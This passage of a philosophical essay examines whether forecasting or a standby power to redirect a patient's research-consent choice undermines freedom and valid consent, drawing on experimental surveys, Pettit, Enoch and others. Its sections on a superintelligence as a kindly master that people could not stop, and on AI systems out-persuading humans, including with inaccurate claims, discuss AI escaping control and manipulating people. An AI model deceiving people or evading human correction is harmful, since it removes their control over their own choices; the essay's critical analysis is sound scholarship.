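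Their fifth experiment is harder for defenders to explain. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), 68 people rated whether someone with *exactly the same* brain activity as Jill could still decide to use her right hand. Those who had read about prediction averaged 5.23, compared with 3.12 for those who had read about manipulation. If the same brain activity can come before either choice, nobody can use it to predict the choice with certainty.

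In the last experiment, the researchers asked people to imagine the universe recreated exactly as it was right before Jill decided. Of those who read about prediction, 69% thought there was some chance, but no certainty, that she would use her other hand this time, as did 48% of those who read about manipulation. This story doesn't strictly rule out chance, so Rose and colleagues count these answers as importing.

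Rose and colleagues also argue that believing Jill is free leads people to think she has other options. In their statistical models, this order fit the data better than the reverse. But participants answered both questions in the same short survey, so it is hard to tell which belief came first.

### The supercomputer again

In *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*, Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues (2020) reused the Jeremy story. They analysed responses from 1,296 Americans, some of whom read about the supercomputer and others about a universe that repeatedly starts over and always turns out the same way. In some versions the main character was a robot. Everyone in the final sample correctly reported what the story said.

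For the key question, participants estimated how likely Jeremy was to do something different from what the computer had predicted. The correct answer was zero, but half of those who read about a particular act gave a higher number, as did 64% of those who read a general description. People who gave a higher number were much more likely to say that the character had free will. Among those who read about a human being and answered zero, only 39% said that he was free, compared with 76% for Jeremy's robbery in the 2005 study.

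This is good evidence that the 2005 survey overstated how many people think free will is compatible with determinism, though 39% is still a sizeable minority. The 39% may not be accurate either. The bottom of the slider was labelled "very unlikely", not "impossible", so someone who moved it up to 2 or 3 may not have been rejecting the story. Some of the people who answered zero may also have misread the story in another way, taking it to mean that Jeremy would rob the bank *whatever he thought or wanted*, a mistake Nahmias calls bypassing. Nadelhoffer and colleagues didn't ask whether Jeremy's reasons had any effect on what he did, so we can't tell how many people made this mistake.

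### What did people mean by "could have"?

The most obvious compatibilist reply is that these participants weren't confused. When they said that Jeremy could have done something else, they may have meant that he would have if something earlier had been different, for example if he had wanted to. That is consistent with determinism.

Nadelhoffer and colleagues anticipate this reply and don't find it plausible. Nearly anything could have gone differently if the past had been different, so there would always be a "chance" in this sense, and the word would be meaningless. The reply also seems to imply that robots are as able to do otherwise as people are, but participants saw the robots' behaviour as less open.

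The first point is persuasive, because "what are the chances?" doesn't sound like a question about a different past. The second is weaker. A compatibilist can say that a person is able to do otherwise because he would have acted differently if he had seen a good reason to. She doesn't have to say the same of everything whose behaviour depends on the past, and participants may have doubted that the robot could recognise reasons.

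Nahmias concedes in a footnote that people may be so committed to undetermined choice that they reject what the story tells them, and he calls for further research to test this. In his favour, 80% of the students in his study with Thompson thought a perfect brain scanner was possible. Those who didn't mostly mentioned the complexity of the brain, the cost, or laws that would prevent it, and none mentioned free will or souls. By contrast, 77% of the people who read about a particular act in the supercomputer version of the 2020 study thought the story was impossible. People may find it easier to accept a prediction made just before a decision than one made before the person was born.

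Nahmias and Thompson also point out that participants stopped calling Jill free when the scientists changed her vote. This shows that people weren't ready to call everybody free no matter what, but not that they accepted perfect prediction when nobody interfered.

### What this means for a hospital that makes mistakes

The dispute matters less for Ana's case than for philosophers who want to know whether common sense is compatibilist. The hospital's forecast can be wrong. If participants thought the brain scanner was very accurate but could still fail, they misread the experiment, but they were imagining something closer to a real system. Their answers suggest that most people wouldn't think Ana was less free just because a system had correctly guessed what she would say. Rose and colleagues don't dispute that people see a large difference between predicting a choice and changing it, and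 their figures show an even larger difference.

People may answer differently about Ana than about patients in general. Nadelhoffer and colleagues describe an experiment by Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe (2007) about a deterministic universe. In it, 72% of participants held a man fully responsible for murdering his family, but when asked whether *anyone* in that universe could be fully responsible, 84% said no. There was no such reversal in the brain-scanner study, where only 12.3% of Nahmias and Thompson's students agreed that people in general would lack free will if the technology existed, though by then they had all read about Jill.

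Surveys like these can show what people mean when they call a choice free. They offer more limited evidence about whether patients would object to a hospital that forecasts their answers, because the students and online participants were all judging somebody else's choice and none of the questions was about consent. Someone might think that prediction leaves Jill free and still feel uneasy about having their own answer forecast, or even choose differently because of the forecast, as people did in the Newcomb experiments.

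A survey cannot settle whether Ana's choice was free. If most people had said that a correct forecast makes a choice unavoidable, they might have made the same mistake as Evodius. Nahmias and colleagues claim only that the view most people share has "squatters' rights", meaning that philosophers who reject it have to explain why. A survey also cannot settle whether the researchers may open Ana's file. If 74% of patients thought that an unused power to change their answers left them free, the hospital would know that most of them were unlikely to complain that the power made them less free, but it would still have to find out whether Ana had given it permission.

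## Does an unused power to redirect a choice make it less free?

The able bystander would have let Ana refuse, but only because someone had set it to. Some students in the brain-scanner study doubted that Jill was free when the scientists could have changed her vote but didn't. Pettit's theory implies that these students noticed something real, at least if "free" is meant in its social sense.

### The kindly master

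The usual argument for the republican theory of freedom starts with a slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he wants, but "only by her leave" (Simpson, 2017, *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*). If freedom just meant that nobody interferes, he would be as free as his neighbours. Republicans think this can't be right, because he still depends on his master's will. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) explains that the Romans called this relationship *dominatio*, from *dominus*, a master.

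Ana is not a slave, so the example applies to her only if she shares whatever makes the slave unfree. On Pettit's account, several things must be true for someone to be unfree in this way.

Someone must have the power to interfere with one of Ana's options, and the able bystander could interfere with a refusal. For Pettit, this matters to Ana's freedom even though she never wanted to refuse. He relies on Isaiah Berlin's objection that if freedom required only the option a person prefers to be open, a prisoner could free himself by learning to enjoy prison.

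The power must also be outside her control. Simpson repeats an example of Pettit's in which a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes him promise to return it only on 24 hours' notice. The friend doesn't dominate the man by keeping the key, because he is following the man's instructions. He would dominate him if he kept it out of concern for the man's health instead. Ana, who knows that she refuses things when she is tired, could similarly ask the hospital to wait a day before recording any refusal. But she has given the hospital no such instructions, and it could change the system's settings tomorrow without asking her.

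Pettit adds that whoever has the power must know about it, though the person under it needn't. If Ana found out years later what the system could have done, he would say she had learned that she wasn't fully free that day. But if the redirection feature had come with a software package and nobody at the hospital had noticed it, the hospital wouldn't have dominated her until someone there learned of it, because people can't decide to use a power they don't know they have.

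Finally, domination is clearly objectionable only if it affects what Pettit calls basic liberties. These are choices people need to flourish in their society, such as managing their own affairs or deciding where to live. Deciding who reads one's medical records seems to be a basic liberty, unlike choosing a chair in the waiting room.

On this account, whoever controls the able bystander dominates Ana, and the forecaster doesn't.

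### What the forecast adds to the power

A forecast makes an existing power much easier to use, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for domination. Pettit's doorkeeper dominates without a forecast, and Ana's forecaster has no power over her answer.

Suppose a hospital wants all 1,000 of its patients to agree, and 300 of them will refuse. Without forecasts, it would have to disable the "no" button on all 1,000 screens, and 300 people would press it and notice that nothing happened. With perfect forecasts, it could tell those 300 a lie that would get them to agree and show everyone else an honest form. It would interfere with fewer people, at less cost, and an inspector who tested the form while posing as a willing patient would find nothing wrong.

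The able bystander does none of this. However, a power is more tempting when it is easy to use and hard to detect, which matters a good deal to Pettit's main opponents.

### Does it matter how likely interference is?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer accept that the slave may be unfree. As Goldwater describes their dispute with Pettit, they think this depends on how likely interference is in the particular case, whereas Pettit thinks a slave is necessarily unfree.

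Carter and Kramer (2008) set out the definition behind this view in *How Changes in One's Preferences Can Affect One's Freedom*. A person is unfree to do something if and only if other people's conduct or dispositions prevent her from doing it. On this definition, Ana was unfree to refuse with the standby intervener because it was disposed to stop any refusal, even though it did nothing. The able bystander had no such disposition, so Ana was as free to refuse as she was with the forecaster.

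In practice, nobody can be certain how a system or its owners would behave. Let q be the probability that they would have redirected Ana's choice if she had been about to refuse. A simple measure of her freedom to refuse is then 1 − q.

| The hospital's power | q | Freedom to refuse, if probability is what matters | Does the hospital dominate her, on Pettit's account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has it and would always use it | 100% | 0 | Yes |
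| Has it and might well use it | 50% | 0.5 | Yes |
| Has it and would hardly ever use it | 1% | 0.99 | Yes |
| Has it and would never use it | 0% | 1 | Yes |
| Doesn't have it | 0% | 1 | No |

As the hospital becomes more trustworthy, Ana's freedom recovers on the probability measure. On Pettit's account, its goodwill restores nothing.

The probability view can explain more of the republican worry than the table suggests. If the hospital asks Ana for permission 50 times over the years, and each refusal has an independent 1% chance of being overridden, the chance that all 50 refusals would stand is about 61% (0.99^50). So a small risk on any one day can become a serious loss of freedom for someone living under the same power for years.

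The chance that a patient's choice will be changed doesn't fully determine what she can complain about. Suppose a software fault at one hospital turns one refusal in a hundred into a yes. At another, an official can overrule any refusal he likes, and does so about once in a hundred times. Ana's refusal has a 99% chance of standing at either hospital, but she has a complaint against the official that she doesn't have against the fault.

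Pettit's 2026 paper describes two separate reasons for concern, both of which apply to this example. One is the probability of interference. The other is being under someone's power, which remains however unlikely interference is.

Carter and Kramer could agree that the official wrongs Ana but deny that this extra wrong makes her less free. In *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, Carter (2008) says that their quarrel with republicans was about what freedom means, not about whether republican policies are acceptable. Carter also argues elsewhere that we need a purely empirical measure of freedom to capture the sense that freedom is valuable as such, and that measure wouldn't include an official's arrogance.

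The comparison has a weakness, because the official sometimes interferes and the able bystander never would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives an example of Ian Shapiro's that favours the probability view. A playground bully could beat up any smaller child, but everyone knows he only beats up the black children. It is hard to believe that he dominates the white children just as much. A powerful person's disposition seems to affect how bad the domination is, even if Pettit is right that a good disposition doesn't end it.

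### Is everyone dominated?

If an unused power is enough for domination, far too much may count as domination. Simpson argues that nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense.

Simpson imagines three masters and a slave. No master is strong enough to interfere alone, but any two are. If one wants to interfere and the other two refuse, the slave depends on both of them continuing to refuse, so he is plainly not free. Now suppose all three are kind. Simpson thinks the slave is still unfree, because he does what he wants only with their joint permission, and it would still make sense for him to flatter them. If one master's kindness doesn't free him, the kindness of three shouldn't either.

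But everyone lives among people who could overpower them by joining forces. The state can't solve this problem, because Pettit relies on citizens being strong enough to resist an oppressive state, and citizens that strong could also oppress any fellow citizen.

Pettit answers by distinguishing a power somebody has from a power somebody might come to have. Strangers who could overpower Ana if they got together aren't yet an agent with power over her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Lovett refines this with the idea of a "latent team", a group whose members have already solved the problem of acting together, or are just about to. Wealthy diners in a restaurant are a latent team if each can count on the others to help throw out a homeless man who comes in to use the toilet. The students in a typical lecture aren't, because although they could drive out the professor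 if they all tried, none of them can expect the rest to join in.

This answer applies easily to some hospitals. If two of three managers have to enter a password before the system can redirect anyone, the managers know about the power and have a procedure for using it, so Ana is still unfree even though they share it.

Software makes other cases harder to judge. The hospital has the power if someone can turn on redirection by changing a setting, and doesn't if a programmer would have to work on it for a year. It is less clear whether the hospital has the power if she could add redirection in an afternoon. Ana takes a minute to answer, so that would be too late to change her answer, but not the answers of tomorrow's patients. Nearly every organisation with an online form is in this position, so Pettit needs to say how close to usable a power has to be before it counts.

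Simpson concludes that freedom always depends partly on other people's virtue, as republicans traditionally believed. If he is right, the hospital's restraint does contribute to freedom.

### Is the complaint about power or about inferiority?

Niko Kolodny agrees that something is wrong in cases like the kindly master's, but he thinks the slave's complaint is better described as being the master's inferior than as being exposed to the master's will. Kolodny also thinks, for reasons similar to Simpson's, that Pettit's concern with what people *could* do makes domination inescapable.

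Pettit replies that a master is first of all someone with power over another person. The master probably ranks higher once everyone knows about the power, but the slave will mainly object to being at the master's mercy. Pettit accepts that complaints about rank and about power can both be legitimate, since slavery is wrong in many ways and the same example can support both complaints.

They differ in Ana's case. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, having less power makes a person inferior only if the inequality registers with her in some way, for example because she submits to it. Ana doesn't know about the inequality. Kolodny also holds that only natural persons can be each other's superiors or inferiors, which excludes both the hospital and its software. And he thinks inequalities matter less when they are brief, limited to one setting or easy to escape.

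So on Kolodny's view, Ana has little to complain about, at least until she learns what the system could have done. But if a patient discovered that her hospital could have reversed any refusal she gave over the past ten years, she would surely object to her position during those years, not only to how she feels now that she knows. Pettit seems to explain cases of hidden power better.

### Would a friendly superintelligence still be a master?

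In 1970, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) uses Pettit's theory to argue that this would not be a good outcome for us.

A superintelligence is a machine far more capable than people at nearly everything. Sparrow thinks one that cared about us would be a kindly master on a larger scale. It might ask what we wanted before acting, but its power would be compatible with our freedom only if we could stop it when it failed to convince us. People who worry about superintelligence usually assume that we couldn't stop it.

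Sparrow argues that we would not be free even under a truly friendly machine that would never want to harm us, because it could still harm us if it wanted to. We would be free only if the machine's design made it impossible for it ever to want this. He isn't sure that such a machine would count as an agent, and he doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. He concludes that, if there is a real risk of creating one, we should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

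Carter and Kramer would be less troubled by a machine that was certain never to interfere, because q would be zero. But that certainty is hard to get. If people can't inspect or correct a machine's motives, they can't check that q is zero, so the probability view also gives them a reason to want control. The hospital's problem is much easier because it can delete the software that redirects patients, whereas a superintelligence's power would come from its general intelligence.

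### Who dominates Ana, the system or the hospital?

Sparrow treats the machine itself as the master. According to Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025), Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram think that algorithms can't be masters because they have no will. They also argue that government by algorithm could reduce domination by leaving officials less discretion. But they say the people who use an algorithm must answer to citizens, or it may just transmit its creators' will.

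Hamilton argues that both algorithms and the companies behind them dominate people. In his example, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements won't spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour because of what the advertising system might do.

That can't be the whole explanation. A man who carries an umbrella also changes his behaviour because of what might happen, but the rain doesn't dominate him. The advertising system is different because people decided how it works and could decide otherwise, which suggests that the domination comes from them.

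Pettit's 2026 paper might allow a system to dominate someone by itself. He counts a system as an agent if it reliably achieves some goal as circumstances change, guided by its representations of those circumstances, even if, like a team of lifeguards, it only has ready-made plans for a limited number of situations. He is writing about groups of people, but the hospital's software might also qualify, because it represents whether Ana is about to refuse and has a way of responding. It is much less clear whether the software knows what it is able to do, which Pettit requires of anyone who dominates.

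Even if the software could dominate Ana, somebody else would also have power over her, because somebody decides whether it lets refusals stand. *Freedom in the Digital Age* (Maas, 2025) focuses on the people who develop and deploy AI systems. These people make decisions that affect everyone else. Others often can't hold them to account because the systems are too opaque, and existing social structures make their decisions harder to challenge. In Ana's case, that person might be an engineer, a manager or someone at the company that supplies the software, and the hospital may not know which.

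### How well can AI change people's minds?

So far we have assumed that anything the able bystander did to redirect Ana would work. Hiding a button takes no intelligence, but persuading someone is harder, and there is now good evidence about how well AI systems do it.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted about 14 minutes. Some of the human persuaders were randomly recruited workers, who could earn only a £10 bonus. The others, including the debaters, could win up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the topics and had about eight hours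 of paid preparation. The researchers measured how far each group of persuaders moved people's ratings compared with a non-political chat.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
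| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The fourth experiment measured what people did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, increased it by 21.3 pence.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and took under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours training with a tool based on the AI that beat them.

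Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy attitudes had also fallen, from 12.9 points to 1.9. But this fading does little to protect Ana, because her yes only has to last until she presses the button.

The system could persuade Ana without interfering in her choice by giving her good reasons and true information, which would leave her options as they were and help her understand them. On Pettit's account, it would interfere if it deceived her or manipulated how she saw her options. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and that participants mostly couldn't tell when their partner's claims were inaccurate. So a system that can persuade Ana honestly can probably also mislead her.

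This is much less than the power the able bystander is supposed to have. About half of the people who initially opposed a proposal still didn't support it after talking to the AI. The other 48% did, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various human groups. The participants had also volunteered for a long conversation with a stranger about policy or charity, which is quite different from spending a minute on a hospital form. The researchers didn't test a system that forecasts a person's refusal and then tries to prevent it.

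Marilyn Friedman has argued against Pettit that a naturally persuasive person could talk gullible people out of their savings, and that it would be unsavoury for the state to hinder persuasiveness. It does seem wrong to say that champion debaters dominate everyone they meet. But a debater who defrauds people risks prosecution, and the people he talks to can ask somebody else. Unlike a debater, the hospital's system also writes the description Ana reads and keeps the record of what she answered.

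### What kind of control would be enough?

Ana's yes was as much her own with the able bystander as with the forecaster. If the system would have let her refuse, she could have refused. But she had no protection if the hospital changed its mind.

A promise from the hospital would make interference less likely, but the hospital could break it. A law against altering refusals would give more protection. Pettit asks that people be secure enough to look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He doesn't require perfect protection, and he thinks social norms can sometimes provide part of that security. But penalties deter only people who might get caught, and forecasts make redirection hard to detect. The law would work better if the system kept a log that the hospital couldn't edit and that outside inspectors read.

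Hamilton recommends giving people explanations of what algorithms recommend, ways to override those recommendations, and institutions they can appeal to. An explanation alone would tell Ana what the system had done but give her no control over it. She would have more control if she could register a refusal somewhere the hospital's software couldn't reach. A setting marked "do not redirect me" wouldn't be enough if the hospital could switch it off.

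One patient can't supervise a hospital's software, so patients might elect a board to supervise it. The board would then have some power over Ana too, which is Simpson's problem on a small scale. A state may be unable to avoid this problem, because it needs power to do its job. But a hospital can get rid of a device that turns refusals into agreements, because it has no good use for one.

The hospital has to tell Ana something about the research, so it can't give up its power over what she reads. As protection against that power, she needs a description that someone independent of the hospital has checked, and enough time to ask that person questions before she answers.

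## Is consent valid if a refusal would have been prevented?

Suppose that when the hospital asked Ana for consent, its device was on standby to prevent her from refusing. She agreed for her own reasons, so the device did nothing. The researchers now want to open her file. They may do so only if her agreement gave them permission, which is a different question from whether she was responsible for agreeing.

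### What consent changes

Ana has a right that strangers not read her medical records, and her consent releases the researchers from their duty not to read them. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, gives the example of a man who is late for a flight and asks to borrow a friend's car. Once she agrees, he doesn't violate her right by taking it, though taking it might still be wrong if the trip is unimportant and her family is left without a car.

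Most philosophers think we have the power to waive our rights by consenting because it gives us control over our lives. If we could never waive our rights over our bodies, nobody could hug us or fix our teeth without violating them. Healey (2022) calls this the Gate Opener Model in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, because it says the point of consent is to let a person decide who may cross the boundaries her rights set.

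Consent also protects the people who receive it. In *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, Bolinger imagines a world without consent, in which a surgeon wrongs a patient by operating unless the patient stably and autonomously wants the operation. He asks for it, but he may be insincere or mistaken about what he wants. If he is and she operates, she wrongs him and may owe him compensation, so she might reasonably decline. In our world, a patient who consents takes that risk on himself.

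Philosophers disagree about what a person has to do to consent. On the mental-state view, Ana consents when she decides to waive her objection, and pressing the button only informs the hospital. Kimberly Ferzan argues that if consent protects autonomy, choosing should be enough. On the communicative view, Ana doesn't consent until she expresses her decision, or at least tries to. Bolinger argues that expressing consent is ordinarily enough, whatever the person privately intended, because other people can only act on what they can observe.

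Renzo defends a version of the mental-state view with the case of a father who sees on a security camera that his estranged son is about to take money from the father's car. The father can't contact his son, but he doesn't want him to become a thief, so he decides to let him have the money. Renzo thinks that the father has consented, but that the son still wrongs him by being willing to take the money without permission.

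Ana satisfies both views because she decided to agree and then pressed "yes". The views could disagree about a patient who wants to refuse but finds only a "yes" button and presses it to get past the screen. That patient hasn't waived anything in her mind. Bolinger needs limits on which behaviour counts as expressing consent, and pressing the only button on a form presumably shouldn't count.

### From blame to permission

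If Frankfurt is right, Jones is to blame for what he did even though Black would have prevented anything else. It doesn't follow that Ana's yes is binding, because people can be responsible for an agreement that gives nobody permission. Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, describes a man called Goodguy, who pays Badguy to avoid a beating. Goodguy may later be proud that he chose the safest course, which makes sense only if paying was his own act, but Badguy still has no right to the money.

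According to McJunkin's *Consent & Causation* (2026), American courts have accepted consent to sex as valid even when someone gave it because of threats or fraud. But when they decide who caused a death, courts may treat a person under similar pressure as not responsible for the result. McJunkin thinks the law of consent should change.

These examples show that Frankfurt's argument alone doesn't establish that Ana's consent is valid. They don't show that her consent is invalid, since Goodguy acted under a threat and Ana did not. She had the same thoughts she would have had in the case with the witness, where the researchers could clearly rely on her answer.

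Being unable to refuse doesn't always invalidate consent, either. A mother whose son needs a kidney may find it unthinkable to say no, but the surgeon shouldn't reject her as a donor for that reason.

The obvious reply is that the mother's own love rules out a refusal, whereas Ana's refusal was ruled out by a device belonging to the people who wanted her to agree. If consent is supposed to give Ana control, she seems never to have had the power to give permission, since she couldn't have withheld it. Similarly, an official who has to stamp every application doesn't decide which ones succeed, even if he approves of them all.

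But the device can only guarantee that Ana says yes, not that she gives permission. Had she been heading for a no, it would have deceived her or interfered with her brain, and the resulting yes would have been invalid. Her file is off limits unless she validly consents, even if she doesn't refuse. The researchers would therefore have wronged her by opening it after an invalid yes, whatever the hospital's records said. So whether they had permission still depended on Ana. The official is in a different position, because his stamp counts even when he has no choice. Ana did lose control over whether the researchers would open the file.

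This argument depends on the redirected yes being invalid, which is less clear if the device would have worked by changing what Ana wanted. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, on the Blog of the APA, Richard Pettigrew describes someone who gives away an ornament because her family always punished her for wanting things for herself. Her generosity is now genuine, but he thinks it would still be somewhat wrong to accept the gift. He contrasts her with Holt, who has a child under unfair pressure and comes to love being a parent by paying attention to the child. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew considers that consent fully effective, because attention leaves people room to make up their own minds, while punishment leaves very little.

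A device that stopped refusals from forming would give Ana no chance to refuse, so a yes it produced wouldn't be valid consent. If the device instead sent her to spend a day with patients who have her father's illness, her yes might well be valid. The hospital could then have obtained valid consent whichever way she was leaning, and the complaint that she couldn't have withheld it would be harder to answer.

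### Ignoring a no and preventing one

A hospital could also guarantee its access to Ana's file by ignoring her answer. It asks, she says yes, and it opens the file, as it would have done even if she had said no.

| | The hospital would have ignored a no | The device would have stopped a no from forming |
|---|---|---|
| Could Ana have refused? | Yes, but it wouldn't have kept the file closed | No |
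| What would she have remembered? | Refusing | Agreeing |
| Would the researchers have had her permission? | No | No |
| Did her actual yes lead them to open the file? | No | Yes |

In one way the device is worse than a hospital that ignores a patient's refusal. The ignored patient knows that she refused and can complain when she finds out what happened, but if the device had kept her refusal from forming, she would see no reason to complain.

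The last row of the table favours the device, though. McJunkin argues that consent should cause what follows, not merely be present. He discusses a Texas case in which a grand jury took a woman's request that an armed intruder wear a condom as a sign of consent. The man would almost certainly have gone ahead whatever she said, so McJunkin thinks she had only "the illusion of control".

McJunkin starts from the lawyer's "but-for" test, under which something causes a result only if the result would not have happened without it. Ana's yes fails this test in both columns, since the researchers would have opened the file anyway. However, the test is misleading when a backup would have produced the same result. If one boy breaks a window while another stands ready to throw a stone, the first boy still broke it. Similarly, the researchers opened Ana's file because the record showed the yes she had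 given by pressing the button, whereas at the hospital that ignores answers, her yes had no effect.

McJunkin also argues that the person who receives consent must act *because* of it, since consent makes an act permissible by giving them a reason to do it. Researchers who would never open a file without a recorded yes seem to meet this condition. It is much less clear that the hospital does, because it had arranged for a yes to be recorded in any case.

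### Is the hospital guided by Ana's answer?

Healey explains why this matters in his criticism of the Gate Opener Model. He imagines a woman called Mary whose husband, Ted, doesn't believe that he needs her consent to have sex with her. Mary can put up a barrier that Ted can't cross, so she has complete control over whether he touches her. She can also decide whether his touching her would wrong her. The Gate Opener Model requires nothing more, yet something is clearly wrong with the marriage. Healey concludes that it also matters whether other people treat our consent as a limit on what they may do, and whether both sides understand that they do.

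The hospital with the standby intervener fails on both counts. It doesn't treat Ana's refusal as a reason to leave her file alone, and she wrongly believes that it does. The device follows her thoughts more closely than a friend could, but only to find out whether it needs to stop her. A burglar also pays close attention to whether the owner is at home. The able bystander has the same forecast and the same power, but it would have accepted a no, so it can be guided by her answer. (She may still object to being in its power.)

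A defender of the Gate Opener Model can say that Ted's disrespect doesn't affect whether Mary consents. Healey replies that Ted can stop being disrespectful only by letting her consent guide him, so our interest in avoiding such treatment should help shape the rules of consent. This seems right, but it doesn't follow that every yes to someone like Ted is invalid. Healey also limits his main claim to close relationships, though he thinks it may extend to a surgeon the patient has just met. A hospital asking for medical records is at least close to the surgeon's case.

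Renzo makes a more precise proposal, that consent is defective when the person who receives it isn't responding to the giver's decision. Defective consent still waives the giver's right, but the recipient may owe her an explanation, an apology or even compensation. Renzo compares it to the order of a general who sees that his troops are about to charge without orders and, to save face, quickly orders them to charge. The order is binding even though the troops don't charge because of it.

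Unlike the general, Ana wasn't adjusting her decision to what would happen anyway. But the hospital's action matched her wishes only by luck, and Renzo thinks a power that works by luck serves us badly. On his account, the researchers may open her file, and the hospital should at least tell her about the device. That verdict seems the most plausible, because Ana did make a decision, even though the hospital didn't respect it.

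### When somebody else controls the device

If an outside company had planted the device without the hospital's knowledge, and honest researchers then asked Ana for her records, would her consent be more valid? That depends partly on whether the validity of consent is determined only by what happens to the person who gives it, or also by how the recipient behaves. Philosophers have tested this with cases of third-party coercion, in which one person forces another to make an agreement with someone else.

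In one of Enoch's cases, Badguy threatens to beat up Goodguy, who hires a bodyguard. The threat causes this agreement, as it caused the payment to Badguy, but the bodyguard is entitled to his fee. Kiener (2022), in *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion*, discusses a similar example from Joseph Millum. Someone threatens to beat up a woman unless she gets a tattoo, and the tattooist can't protect her in any other way. She explains this and asks him to go ahead. Kiener thinks the tattooist doesn't wrong her, since she has no reason to resent him or demand an apology. He concludes that consent is invalid if it was "obtained by" coercion, but not if coercion "merely motivated" it, and that the difference depends on how the recipient of the consent behaves.

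Enoch agrees with Kiener about the cases but thinks this explanation comes close to renaming the puzzle, because we still need to know why the same threat invalidates one agreement and not the other. He answers that people always consent to one thing *rather than another*. Goodguy might validly agree to pay a bodyguard rather than face Badguy alone, without validly agreeing to pay Badguy rather than keep his money. Ana weighed sharing her records against keeping them private, and she agreed to the first rather than the second. A critic could object that keeping them private wasn't really an option for her. But that isn't why she agreed, whereas Goodguy paid because Badguy had taken away the option of keeping his money safely.

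Bajaj and Tomlin (2023), in *Consenting Under Coercion*, doubt that consent under a severe threat is ever fully valid. In their first case, someone will kill a woman unless she has sex with another man, who overhears the threat. In the second, she only has to *consent* to sex to save her life, so the man could let her say yes and then leave her alone. They think it is permissible for him to have sex with her in the first case if she agrees, but that he seriously wrongs her if he does so in the second. They argue that her consent weakens but doesn't remove his duty not to touch her. Saving her life outweighs what remains of that duty in the first case, but in the second, sex isn't needed to save her.

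If the device had threatened patients into agreeing, their consent might be partly valid in this sense. The researchers would still need a strong reason to override the rest of their duty, and getting a larger sample is hardly comparable to saving a life. If the device had worked by hypnosis, the comparison would fail, because the bodyguard can respect the choice Goodguy makes under pressure, whereas a hypnotised patient makes no choice. Honest researchers who relied on her agreement would be blameless, but they wouldn't have her permission.

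None of these accounts gives much reason to doubt that Ana's own consent is valid, whoever controls the device, because the device wasn't used to obtain her consent and didn't motivate it.

But the researchers' position changes once they find out about the device. Healey compares consent to a traffic light that two people can see and one of them controls. If somebody has rewired the light so that it almost never turns red, a driver can no longer learn much from a green light. With the device that was right nine times in ten, about a third of the recorded agreements came from patients whom it had redirected. Ana's permission may be valid, but the researchers can't know that from her recorded yes alone. They should check the device's log, or have someone switch it off and ask her again.

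### Why ask, if the answer is known?

If the hospital already knows that Ana will agree, asking her may seem like a formality. Doctors sometimes treat patients without asking them. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, starts with an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion. She can't consent, but she would if she were awake, and this seems to help make the transfusion permissible. In another example, a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, and the only person who knows it is unsafe doesn't share a language with him. That person may hold him back, since he would agree if he understood.

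Enoch considers two objections to giving hypothetical consent any weight. The first is that consent matters only when somebody actually gives it, just as a thirsty person gets no relief from water that would have been there in other circumstances. The second is that hypothetical consent seems to add nothing to the reasons behind it. The unconscious patient would agree to treatment because she wants to live and be with the people she loves, and these already seem to be good enough reasons to treat her.

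The second objection is less convincing when patients have different beliefs. Two unconscious patients might have the same injury and need a transfusion to survive, though one belongs to a faith that forbids it. A doctor who ignored what that patient would have said would be ignoring something central to his life. A critic can answer that his faith is what matters, and that his hypothetical refusal only reflects it. Enoch thinks hypothetical consent can still matter when it rests on a person's deepest commitments.

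He distinguishes two things people want when they want autonomy. Non-alienation means, roughly, that what happens to a person fits her own deep commitments. Sovereignty means that she has the final say. Hypothetical consent can serve non-alienation but not sovereignty. A forecast that Ana would share her records for her father's sake is evidence that sharing them fits what she cares about, but it doesn't give her any say.

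This explains when a predicted yes can stand in for an actual one. If Ana were unconscious and needed blood, she couldn't have the final say in time, but doctors could at least do what fitted her commitments, and a good forecast would help them find out what that was. The forecast would be a poor guide if it had the same fault as the digital twins that accepted a risky vaccine on behalf of people who had refused it. But when the hospital wants her records for research, she is awake and looking at the screen, so asking her takes only a minute, and nobody will die if she says no.

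A more accurate forecast wouldn't change this. Renzo imagines a device that reliably detects what people *want*. Even if it showed that a friend wanted to lend her car, a borrower would still have to wait for her decision, because she might refuse. He thinks that if a device detected her *decision* to waive her right, the borrower could act on its signal before she said anything. The hospital's forecast resembles the first device, because it predicts a decision Ana hasn't yet made.

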